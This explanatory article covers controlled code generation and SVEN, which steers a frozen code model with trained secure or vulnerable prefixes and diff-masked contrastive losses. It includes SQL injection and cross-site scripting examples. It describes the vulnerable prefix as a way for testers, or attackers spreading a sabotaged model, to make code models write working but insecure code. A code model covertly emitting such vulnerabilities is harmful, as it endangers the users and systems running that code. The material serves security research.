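# Learned security prefixes and diff-masked losses for controlled code generation

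## What is controlled code generation, and why was it proposed?

Controlled code generation is the task of completing a program given a prompt and a property that the code should have. He and Vechev (2023) introduced the task in *Large Language Models for Code*, with security as the property, which can be set to either secure or vulnerable. A developer can choose "secure" to harden a code-writing model, while a tester can choose "vulnerable" to find out how far the model's output can degrade. In both cases the code must still do what the prompt asks.

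Controlled code generation was proposed because, by 2022, more and more programmers were accepting code suggestions from AI models, and several studies had found that a large share of those suggestions contained known kinds of vulnerability. This was partly due to how these models generate code.

### How a code model writes a program

A code model is a language model trained largely on source code. It processes text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it samples a special end token or reaches a length limit. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the software pick the most likely token more often.

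The probability of a whole program $\mathbf{x}$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{t=1}^{|\mathbf{x}|} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before it, including the prompt.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that real programs receive high probability. The usual loss, meaning the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative log-likelihood:

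$$-\log P(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token contributes its own term. Suppose the model gave the three tokens in a fragment probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The fragment's probability is 0.04 and its loss (in natural logarithms) is 3.22, of which 2.30 comes from the last token, which the model predicted worst.

This loss does not measure security. If half of the public code for a routine task does it unsafely, a model that fits the data well will do it unsafely about half the time. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) also points out that the model underlying GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI code assistant, produces the most likely continuation of the text before it, which may not be the best one by any other standard.

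### One vulnerability in detail

One of the test cases that Pearce and colleagues wrote for Copilot is a web page through which people unsubscribe from a mailing list. The program takes an email address from the visitor's request and deletes the matching row from a database. Here are two ways to write the line that does the deleting:

```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
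cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

The upper line pastes the visitor's text straight into the database command. If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address, the condition becomes true for every row, and the command deletes the whole list. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language the command is written in. The lower line passes the address separately, so the database treats it as data whatever it contains.

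For an ordinary email address, the two lines do the same thing, so both will pass a test that checks only whether unsubscribing works. They are also identical up to `email = `, where a model generating code from left to right samples either a quotation mark or the placeholder `%s`. That choice largely determines whether the program is secure.

The Common Weakness Enumeration is a catalogue of weakness types maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Each entry is known as a CWE, and SQL injection is CWE-89. The catalogue has more than 400 categories for software, arranged from broad families to narrow variants, and MITRE regularly publishes a list of the 25 most dangerous. That list also includes out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), where a program reads past the end of a block of memory, and path traversal (CWE-22), where a crafted file name leads outside the intended folder. One program can contain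 several of these weaknesses. A login function may be open to SQL injection and also store passwords carelessly, and a study that checks only for SQL injection will count the function as safe once the query is fixed.

### How researchers measure security and function

Checking thousands of generated programs by hand is slow, so most studies use a static analyzer, which looks for vulnerabilities in code without running it. The usual choice is GitHub's CodeQL, whose users write queries that describe dangerous patterns. A query for SQL injection, for example, looks for paths that let text from a web request reach a database command without being sanitized.

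A clean result from an analyzer means only that no rule matched. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from SecurityEval, an early benchmark, in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of Copilot's code samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. In work that also relied on CodeQL, He and Vechev found errors in two of its official queries, one that missed a real vulnerability and one that raised a false alarm. They reported both errors, and CodeQL's developers confirmed them.

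The main measure He and Vechev use is the security rate. For each test scenario, they drew 25 completions from the model, removed duplicates and anything that would not compile or parse, and ran a CodeQL query for the one weakness the scenario targets. The security rate is the percentage of the remaining programs in which the query finds nothing. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and reported the average. For example, when Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot on the unsubscribe page, 8 of its 12 distinct, valid programs were vulnerable, which is a security rate of 33%.

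This measure counts duplicate programs only once, so it does not give the probability that the next completion will be safe. For example, a model that writes the same safe program 24 times and a vulnerable one once scores 50%. The score also does not depend on whether the code works, so a function that compiles and does nothing counts as secure.

Function therefore needs a score of its own, and the standard one is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes a task's unit tests. (A unit test calls a piece of code with known inputs and checks the results.) Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it on HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems with 7.7 tests each on average. Drawing just $k$ programs per problem gives a noisy estimate. They instead drew a larger number $n$, usually 200, counted the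 $r$ programs that passed, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ programs that contain no working one. With ten programs, two of which work, 56 of the 252 possible selections of five contain only failures, so pass@5 for that problem is 0.78. The more obvious formula, $1-(1-0.2)^5$, gives 0.67 and underestimates pass@5 on average. The score depends heavily on $k$. Codex, the OpenAI model whose family gave rise to Copilot, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

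He and Vechev measured pass@k on HumanEval and security rates on a separate set of security scenarios, so the two results come from different programs. Later studies addressed this weakness with secure-pass@k, which requires the same program to pass both the functional tests and the security check.

### The problem in 2022 and 2023, and now

A study by Pearce and colleagues set the direction for this research. They wrote 89 incomplete programs, each of which could gain one particular weakness if completed naively, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 distinct, valid programs that resulted were vulnerable.

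The largest part of the experiment covered 18 of MITRE's top 25 weaknesses, with three scenarios for each. In this part, half of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs contained the target weakness. In one C scenario, the program reserves memory for a record and then fills it in. All 24 valid completions used the memory without checking that the reservation had succeeded. Copilot's ranking of its suggestions was little help, since the top suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios, almost exactly the rate for suggestions overall.

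Pearce and colleagues chose these scenarios because they were risky, so 40% is not an estimate of how often Copilot's code is vulnerable in general. Their count within the scenarios was cautious, because they marked a program as vulnerable only if it definitely was and looked only for the weakness that the scenario targeted.

He and Vechev cite a later run of the same evaluation on several other code models, in which roughly 40% of the code was again insecure. They also cite a study of ChatGPT in which 16 of 21 programs fell below minimal security standards. ChatGPT corrected 7 of the 16 after further prompting.

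How much of this ended up in finished software was less clear, since developers can reject or repair suggestions. A follow-up study by the researchers who had tested Copilot found that people working with an AI assistant did not produce significantly more security bugs. But Santos de Moura and colleagues cite another user study, in which developers with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. Either way, someone still had to catch the flaws, during coding or afterwards, and Copilot alone had more than a million users.

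Current models do better, but they still write insecure code. In October 2026 Santos de Moura and colleagues published a test of 32 models on 119 tasks, each asking for a single function in one of five programming languages. The prompts did not mention security. The researchers ran functional tests on every generated program, then gave it an input designed to trigger the security weakness relevant to the task. Among the newest flagship models of the seven families in the study, the share of single attempts that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of the Gemini model's attempts worked, about three in ten of its working programs were insecure.

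These percentages can't be compared with the Copilot figure, because the tasks, the method of checking and the denominator all differ. Comparisons within the study are safer. GPT-5.6 Sol's share is 17.5 percentage points below that of GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of 2024. But nearly all working code for tasks involving log injection (CWE-117), where an attacker forges entries in a program's log, was still insecure in every family.

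### Security as an input

He and Vechev's idea was to let the user choose the property before the model starts writing. Let $c$ stand for the property, with the value sec or vul. Controlled code generation means sampling a program from

$$P(\mathbf{x} \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{|\mathbf{x}|} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c).$$

This formula differs from the ordinary one only in the $c$ in each factor. The model still generates tokens one at a time, from left to right. In the unsubscribe page example, suppose the uncontrolled model gives the quotation mark a probability of 0.6 and the placeholder 0.4. Setting $c$ = sec should make the placeholder much more likely than the quotation mark, and setting $c$ = vul should do the reverse. This only shifts probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that any single program will have the requested property. The name and formulation follow earlier work on controlled text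 generation, in which researchers steer the sentiment or toxicity of prose while trying to keep it fluent.

Controlled code generation resembles three established tasks in computer security. Vulnerability detection takes a complete program $\mathbf{x}$ and predicts whether it is secure ($c$), whereas controlled generation starts from $c$ and produces $\mathbf{x}$. Vulnerability repair produces a safe version of a program known to be unsafe, and bug injection turns a sound program into a flawed one. All three tasks act on existing code, and repair and injection also require knowing whether that code is secure. Controlled generation controls code as the model writes it and needs no detector when it runs.

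Controlled code generation differs from the protection that GitHub added to Copilot in February 2023, which blocked insecure coding patterns. GitHub described that system only briefly, in a blog post, and He and Vechev took it to be a filter that ran after the model had generated code and covered three CWEs at the time. They considered the two approaches compatible, since a filter can still check what a steered model writes.

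### What a solution had to achieve

He and Vechev set three requirements, the first of which was modularity. Retraining a large model, or even fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), changes all of its weights and can be prohibitively expensive. They wanted a separate part that a user could train cheaply, attach to an existing model and remove. This part also had to learn from few examples, because good collections of real vulnerabilities are scarce.

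The second requirement was to control security without losing function. This is the harder one to satisfy because security and function can conflict. A model that avoids every risky operation will look very secure but be useless to a programmer. The code must also work when $c$ = vul, because users would soon notice and abandon a sabotaged model whose code failed, and an attacker would then be unable to spread it.

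The third requirement was clean training data. Public vulnerability fixes are the obvious source because each one supplies an unsafe and a safe version of the same code. But programmers often tidy up code or add features in the same change, and a model trained on such pairs would learn those edits along with the security fix. The examples also had to resemble everyday programming so that the control would work on code from other projects.

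To meet these demands, He and Vechev built SVEN. It keeps the code model's weights frozen during training and steers the model with a prefix, a short sequence of trained vectors placed before the prompt. SVEN has a secure prefix and a vulnerable prefix, and the user attaches the one that matches the chosen $c$.

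## How can a few trained vectors steer a frozen model?

A code model's next prediction depends on its weights and on the text so far, so a prompt can change the prediction while the weights stay fixed. A prefix also works by changing the context the model predicts from, but it consists of vectors learned in training instead of words chosen by a person.

### Attention

SVEN steers transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Attention is the step that combines them. For the token at the current position, the model takes the dot product of that token's query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ so far, including the current one. This gives one score per token. The model turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses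 the weights to average the values $v_j$:

$$s_j = \frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_l}}, \qquad o = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors and $o$ is the output. A token whose key matches the query well gets a large weight, so its value has a large effect on the output. On the unsubscribe page, for example, a model about to write the database command might put a large weight on the variable `email`.

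Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The layer then combines the heads' outputs, transforms them further and passes the result to the next layer.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and earlier ones, so they never change once the model has computed them. The software can store them and reuse them at every later step. He and Vechev call the keys and values stored for one token, one of each per layer, its "hidden state". The store is normally empty before the first token.

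### Prefix tuning

Prefix tuning fills the store with trained keys and values before the first real token arrives. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) developed the method as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning, starting from the fact that context alone can steer a model. For example, a model gives "Obama" a much higher probability after the word "Barack". The right context might also make a model perform a whole task, but the right words are hard to find because, unlike a vector, a word can't be changed by a tiny amount to check whether the result improves.

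To train a prefix, a developer first chooses its length $N$ and creates a table with $N$ rows. Each row holds a key and a value for every layer, just as the store would for a real token. The software loads the table and runs the frozen model on a training text. In every layer, the model scores each token's query against the prefix's keys as well as the real ones. The software then computes the loss and adjusts the table by gradient descent. It works out how a small change to each number in the table would affect the loss, then moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it. The model's weights don't change. After repeating this on many texts, the developer saves the table as the finished prefix. SVEN's losses focus on the code that a security fix changed.

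Li and Liang found that adjusting the table directly was unstable, and the results depended heavily on the starting values and step size. So they generated the table from a smaller one through an extra network, which they discarded after training. In SVEN, He and Vechev adjust the prefixes directly.

Li and Liang tested prefixes on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by having it describe data tables. Training a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the model worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. When another model summarized news articles, a prefix of the same relative size did slightly worse than fine-tuning, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries.

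### What a prefix does inside one head

The effect on a single head has a simple form, which He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived. (This is Junxian He, not SVEN's Jingxuan He.) Suppose the prefix adds $N$ positions with keys $p_i$ and values $u_i$, and let $r_i = q \cdot p_i/\sqrt{d}$ be their scores. Write $Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$ for the total over the real tokens and $Z_P = \sum_i e^{r_i}$ for the total over the prefix. The head now averages over both groups:

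$$o' = \frac{\sum_i e^{r_i}u_i + \sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{Z_P + Z}.$$

From the definition of $o$, the sum over the real tokens equals $Z\,o$. The sum over the prefix equals $Z_P\,b$, where $b = \sum_i e^{r_i}u_i / Z_P$ is the output the head would give if it had only the prefix to draw on. Therefore

$$o' = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\, b, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_P + Z}.$$

The new output is a weighted mix of the old output $o$ and a term from the prefix, and $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. In the first layer, $o$ is what the frozen model would have computed without the prefix. In higher layers, $o$ may differ from that because the prefix has already altered the inputs.

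As an example, take a head with two real tokens, whose scores are 1.10 and 0. Then $e^{s_j}$ is about 3 for one token and 1 for the other, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, the output is $(1.5, 1)$. Now add a prefix with one position, a score of 1.39 and the value $(-1, 3)$. Since $e^{1.39}$ is about 4, $\lambda = 4/(4+4) = 0.5$, and the new output is

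$$0.5\,(1.5, 1) + 0.5\,(-1, 3) = (0.25, 2).$$

The prefix has moved the output halfway toward its own value. Later layers receive this altered vector, so the next-token probabilities change too.

The same prefix can have almost no effect elsewhere in the program. Suppose the query at another position matches the prefix's key poorly, giving a score of $-1.61$, and everything else is unchanged. Then $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the output is $(1.38, 1.10)$, close to the original. Training can therefore shape a prefix's keys so that it acts strongly where the model is about to build a database query and weakly where it is naming a variable.

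Longer text also tends to weaken the prefix's influence. Every later token can still attend to the prefix, but each real token adds to $Z$ and so tends to lower $\lambda$. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) makes this point for inputs that are long relative to the prefix. If all scores were equal, eight prefix positions would receive 8% of the attention alongside 92 real tokens, but only 0.8% alongside 1,000. To receive half the attention alongside 1,000 tokens, each prefix key would need a score about 4.8 higher than the real tokens' scores. Training can produce such keys, but a prefix trained on short programs may be weaker in long ones. He and Vechev trained on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens.

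### Size and training cost

He and Vechev worked mainly with CodeGen, a family of open code models. According to the specifications in *CodeGen* (2022), the 2.7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of width 80, so a key or a value for one layer contains 2,560 numbers. SVEN's prefixes for this model have eight positions. One prefix therefore has

$$8 \times 32 \times 2 \times 2{,}560 = 1{,}310{,}720$$

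parameters, where the 2 stands for keys and values. The secure and vulnerable prefixes together have about 2.6 million. He and Vechev give their size as 0.094% of the model. Dividing by exactly 2.7 billion gives 0.097%, and the small gap suggests that the model really has about 2.79 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, one prefix takes up 2.6 megabytes, while the model takes up more than 5 gigabytes.

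He and Vechev aimed for about 0.1% on every model, so their prefixes have 5 to 15 positions. InCoder and SantaCoder in the table are two other open code models.

| Model | Positions per prefix | Size relative to model | Training time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350M | 5 | 0.115% | 0.5 hours | under 40 GB |
| SantaCoder, 1.3B | 8 | 0.120% | 0.5 hours | under 40 GB |
| CodeGen, 2.7B | 8 | 0.094% | 1 hour | under 40 GB |
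| CodeGen, 6.1B | 12 | 0.092% | 2.5 hours | under 80 GB |
| InCoder, 6.7B | 15 | 0.118% | 2 hours | under 80 GB |

Training the original models takes clusters of GPUs days to months. Training a prefix saves less memory than the prefix's size might suggest, because it still requires running the whole model on each training text and tracing the loss back through all the layers. It also requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send text to a company's model can't train a prefix for it.

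### Prompt tuning and written prompts

Prompt tuning, a related method, also trains vectors while the model stays frozen. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes it as a simplification of prefix tuning. It places trained vectors only at the model's input, where the vectors for real tokens normally go, and the frozen model computes the keys and values for those positions. A written prompt allows even less freedom because every input vector must belong to a real token.

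*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that in models that generate from left to right, any prompt, trained or written, is equivalent to some prefix. The prompt's positions draw only on one another, so their keys and values don't depend on the text that follows. A developer could compute them once, save them and load them as a prefix, and the model would behave identically as long as the following text kept its position numbers. Not every prefix is equivalent to a prompt, however, because some contain keys and values that no prompt would produce.

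Varying a trained vector at a single position can also produce more distinct outputs than varying the word there. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) gave LLaMA-7B, an open language model, each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary on its own and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied one trained vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively.

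A written instruction might still work in practice, and it takes much less work than training a prefix. He and Vechev therefore tried steering CodeGen-2.7B with the comments "The following code is secure" and "The following code is vulnerable". The comments gave no control over security. But CodeGen was trained to continue text and code, not to follow instructions, and the test used only one wording for each property.

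A year later, *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a successor to SVEN called SafeCoder, gave instructions a fairer test on four models trained to follow them. One prompt described only the task, another also asked for code without vulnerabilities, and a third named and described the CWE that the scenario targeted. The table gives the percentage of secure code.

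| Model | Task only | General security instruction | Instruction naming the CWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | 63.3 | 67.8 | 71.0 |
| OctoCoder | 60.5 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct-7B | 63.1 | 64.9 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 54.7 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Every instruction helped a little. The general one added 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points and the specific one 2.7 to 7.7, but a programmer rarely knows in advance which weakness to name. Even with that help, at least about 30% of programs were still insecure. All four models are much weaker than current ones, so these figures may understate what a security instruction can do today.

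He and Vechev also fine-tuned all of CodeGen's weights on SVEN's training set with the two comments included. The resulting model still offered no control over security and completely lost its ability to write working code. They took this as evidence for prefixes over text prompts. The result is only weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, because SafeCoder later made models more secure, with little loss of usefulness, by training their weights on a mix of security examples and ordinary data.

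### What a prefix cannot do

The mixture formula also implies that a prefix can reduce a head's attention to the real tokens but can't change their relative weights. In the worked example, the head weights its two real tokens at 0.75 and 0.25. Adding the prefix with $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers these weights to 0.375 and 0.125, which is still a ratio of 3 to 1. Petrov and colleagues prove that this ratio stays constant within a layer that receives the same inputs, and they confirmed it in the first layer of LLaMA. The only other thing a prefix can do in that layer is pull the output toward its own values, in one fixed direction if it has a single position or within a space of at most $N$ dimensions if it has $N$. Fine-tuning doesn't have these limits because it can change how the model computes queries and keys.

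To see what this means for learning, they trained very small transformers to sort lists of ten digits. One model, with a single layer and a single head, learned to sort in ascending order and got 91% of lists right. When they then tried to make it sort in descending order, fine-tuning reached 85% and a prefix scored 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prefix could not reverse that order.

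Prefixes worked much better when the model had already learned the task. Another small model was trained equally often on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. When nothing indicated which task to do, it got each one right about a quarter of the time. A one-position prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the model prepares all four answers in parallel and the prefix favors one of them. Consistent with this, the model's internal vectors formed a separate cluster for each prefix.

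In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix could even combine skills. It reached 93% on sorting a list in ascending order and then adding one, which the model had not been trained on as a single task. But it reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which requires a skill that none of the four tasks teaches. In a smaller model, LoRA, which trains compact updates to the weights, learned the counting task with exactly as many parameters as a prefix that failed, so a lack of parameters doesn't explain such failures.

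These limits are looser across a whole network. A prefix changes the output of one layer, which is the input to the next, so it can change the next layer's attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. This is compatible with the proof, which covers only a single layer with fixed inputs. Petrov and colleagues also analyzed two layers in a simplified network and found that the prefix's influence on the second layer was still restricted. It could make a token more or less prominent but couldn't create a new rule for matching tokens.

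*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses probability theory to reach a similar limit. It treats a trained model as a predictor that has learned a range of tasks and infers the current one from the text so far. A prompt acts as evidence about the task. For some target tasks, no prompt is enough to produce the best predictions, and only changing the weights will help.

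For code security, a prefix's effect depends largely on what the frozen model can already write. Copilot produced both safe and unsafe database queries for the unsubscribe page, so a prefix for a model like that only has to favour one kind over the other. The theory gives less reason for optimism about a weakness whose safe solution was very rare in the model's training data. It also suggests that a vulnerable prefix mostly brings out flaws the model can already produce. Petrov and colleagues worked mostly with toy problems and leave open how strictly any of this applies to large models. They also cite their later proof that some specially constructed transformers can approximate any function when given the right prefix.

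A more practical limit, according to He and Vechev, is that SVEN's prefix does not depend on the user's prompt. The model receives the same trained keys and values whether it is completing a Python web page or a C function that copies memory, and one secure prefix has to cover all nine CWEs in the training set. The context still affects how much attention each prefix position gets, as in the worked example, but it can't change the keys and values themselves. He and Vechev suggest that a prefix computed from the prompt could be more expressive and more accurate.

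## How does training focus on the code that a fix changed?

SVEN learns from fix pairs, the versions of a function before and after a vulnerability fix. The fix usually leaves most of the function unchanged. He and Vechev designed SVEN's training on the premise that the few changed tokens determine whether the program is secure and the rest of the code is neutral. The losses that teach security therefore cover only the changed tokens, while a KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the others.

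### Token masks

One pair in SVEN's training set comes from a Python project on GitHub. Before the fix, a function returned some web content without checking it:

```python
async def html_content(self):
    content = await self.content
    return content
```

An untrusted user may have written that content. If it includes a script, the script can run in the browser of anyone who opens the page, an attack known as cross-site scripting (CWE-79). The programmer fixed this by passing the content through `markupsafe.escape`, which replaces characters such as `<` with codes that a browser displays as plain text:

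```python
async def html_content(self):
    content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)
    return content
```

Each training program needs a token mask, a list with a 1 for every changed token and a 0 for every other token. He and Vechev tried three definitions of "changed". A program-level mask has a 1 for every token in the function, so it does not separate changed code from unchanged code. A line-level mask has a 1 for every token on a changed line, and the GitHub record of the fix lists those lines. A character-level mask has a 1 only where the characters differ, which the diff-match-patch library finds by comparing the two versions.

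Here are the masks for the line that changed, counting each word and punctuation mark as one token. (A real tokenizer would cut the text into somewhat different pieces.) In the secure version:

| Token | `content` | `=` | `markupsafe` | `.` | `escape` | `(` | `await` | `self` | `.` | `content` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
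| Character mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the vulnerable version:

| Token | `content` | `=` | `await` | `self` | `.` | `content` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Character mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The line-level and character-level masks are zero on the other two lines of the function. In the secure program, the program-level mask selects all 20 tokens, the line-level mask selects 11, and the character-level mask selects 5. In the vulnerable program, which has 15 tokens, the same masks select 15, 6 and 0.

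The vulnerable version's character mask is empty because the fix inserted text without deleting any. Fixes often do this, as when a programmer changes the check `i < 3` to `i < 3 && i >= 0`. With an empty mask, the vulnerable program adds nothing to the security losses, so the vulnerable prefix gets no training in writing the unsafe line. He and Vechev therefore used character masks for secure programs and line masks for vulnerable ones. In the sanitizer example, the secure prefix trains on the five tokens of the sanitizer call, and the vulnerable prefix trains on the six tokens of the unsafe line.

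The mixed scheme does not help with every insertion. If a fix only adds whole new lines, such as a separate null-pointer check, the vulnerable version has no changed lines, so its line mask is also empty.

### The masked language-modelling loss

To make the right code likely at the masked tokens, SVEN uses the ordinary negative log-likelihood, with each token's term multiplied by its mask entry $m_t$:

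$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|\mathbf{x}|} m_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c).$$

The property $c$ is sec for a program after its fix and vul for the program before the fix. The probability comes from the frozen model with the matching prefix attached. A token with $m_t = 0$ adds nothing to this loss but is still part of the model's context. When the model predicts `markupsafe`, for example, the context includes the function's name and `content =`, as it would when completing a programmer's code.

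Suppose the secure prefix gives the five masked tokens, in order, probabilities of 0.30, 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.97. The loss is then 1.41, of which 1.20 comes from the first token, `markupsafe`. The other four are easy to predict once the sanitizer's name is there, so training on this program mostly changes what the model chooses right after `content =`.

With a program-level mask, the other 15 tokens would also count toward the loss. If each had a probability of 0.6, they would add 7.66, and the share due to `markupsafe` would fall from 85% to 13%. Training would then mostly teach the prefix to reproduce this project's ordinary code. The dilution is worse in longer functions. In an early version of SVEN's training set, the functions for out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125) averaged 188 lines.

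### The contrastive loss

The language-modelling loss trains each prefix only on its own kind of program. Nothing in it stops the vulnerable prefix from also giving `markupsafe` a high probability. SVEN therefore has a contrastive loss, which compares the two prefixes on the same token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|\mathbf{x}|} m_t \log \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \neg c)}.$$

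Here $\neg c$ is the opposite property. To compute this loss, the software runs the model on the training program once with each prefix. Gradient descent then adjusts both prefixes, raising the token's probability under the one that matches the program and lowering it under the other. For the vulnerable version of the example, this makes `await` straight after `content =` more likely under the vulnerable prefix and less likely under the secure one.

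Suppose the token `markupsafe` in the secure program has probability 0.30 under the secure prefix and 0.10 under the vulnerable one. The fraction is $0.30/(0.30+0.10) = 0.75$, so the contrastive loss is $-\ln 0.75 = 0.288$. The table shows both losses for this token at different probabilities.

| Probability under secure prefix | Probability under vulnerable prefix | Language-modelling loss | Contrastive loss |
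|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.204 | 0.288 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.507 | 0.288 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.693 |
| 0.30 | 0.03 | 1.204 | 0.095 |

If both probabilities fall tenfold, the contrastive loss stays at 0.288, because it depends only on their ratio. A model trained on this loss alone could almost never write the sanitizer under the secure prefix, as long as it wrote it even less often under the vulnerable one. The language-modelling loss prevents this, because the same tenfold fall raises it from 1.204 to 3.507. But it doesn't depend on how likely the sanitizer is under the vulnerable prefix, so the contrastive loss is needed to lower that probability.

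The contrastive loss also gives more weight to tokens that the two prefixes don't yet distinguish. It compares the probabilities that the correct and wrong prefixes give a token. The magnitude of its slope with respect to the logarithm of either probability is the wrong prefix's share of their sum. That share is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal, 0.25 when the correct prefix gives 0.30 and the wrong one gives 0.10, and about 0.09 when they give 0.30 and 0.03.

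SVEN minimizes a weighted sum of these two losses and the KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w_{\text{CT}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} + w_{\text{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

He and Vechev set $w_{\text{CT}}$ to 4. On CodeGen-2.7B, raising it from 0.25 to 4 improved control over security without much loss of functional correctness. Above 4, control was still good, but the model became significantly worse at writing working code.

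### Contrastive prefixes before SVEN

The idea of training opposed prefixes against each other is older than SVEN. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, used it to steer the sentiment, toxicity and topic of English text written by a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. They trained one prefix per attribute $y$, such as positive or negative sentiment, and added what they called a discriminative loss to the ordinary language-modelling loss. When all attributes are equally likely beforehand, it is

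$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\log \frac{P(\mathbf{x} \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} P(\mathbf{x} \mid y')}.$$

They also trained prefixes without this loss, which is ordinary prefix tuning. The table compares the results. Except for toxicity, the figures are the percentage of completions that had the intended attribute according to a separate classifier.

| Task | No prefix | Ordinary prefix | Prefix with discriminative loss |
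|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 57.4 | 51.7 | 21.7 |
| Negative sentiment | 43.8 | 65.1 | 79.9 |
| Positive sentiment | 56.2 | 75.5 | 83.3 |
| Topic, 4 options | 25.0 | 85.5 | 91.6 |
| Topic, 14 options | 7.2 | 56.5 | 90.3 |

The ordinary prefix did reasonably well on sentiment but barely reduced toxicity. Qian and colleagues explain that a model can write about a topic by using certain words more often, whereas avoiding toxicity means leaving words out, which the ordinary loss doesn't teach. Secure code often requires the same kind of avoidance. The improvement came with some loss of fluency. With 14 topics, the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is according to a larger language model, rose from 25.2 to 35.4.

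*Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) later reported smaller gains from contrastive training. The share of text with the right sentiment rose from 71.9% to 78.7%, and the share on the right topic rose only from 84.8% to 85.8%.

SVEN's contrastive loss compares the prefixes separately at each masked token, whereas Qian and colleagues compare the probabilities of the whole text. Whole-text comparison suits sentiment, which can show anywhere in a review. In code, the loss could fall without the prefixes learning anything about security. Suppose a program has 40 neutral tokens and each is 5% more likely under the matching prefix, perhaps because of differences in formatting. The whole program is then $1.05^{40}$, or about seven times, as likely under that prefix. The whole-text loss is 0.13, compared with 0.69 for two identical prefixes, even if both prefixes give the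 sanitizer the same probability. SVEN's mask excludes those 40 tokens, so the loss stays high until the prefixes differ on the changed code.

### How much the masks matter

He and Vechev compared masks by training prefixes for CodeGen-2.7B with each of the three mask levels and with the mixed scheme. The mixed scheme performed best, followed by line masks or character masks used for both versions, and program-level masks performed worst.

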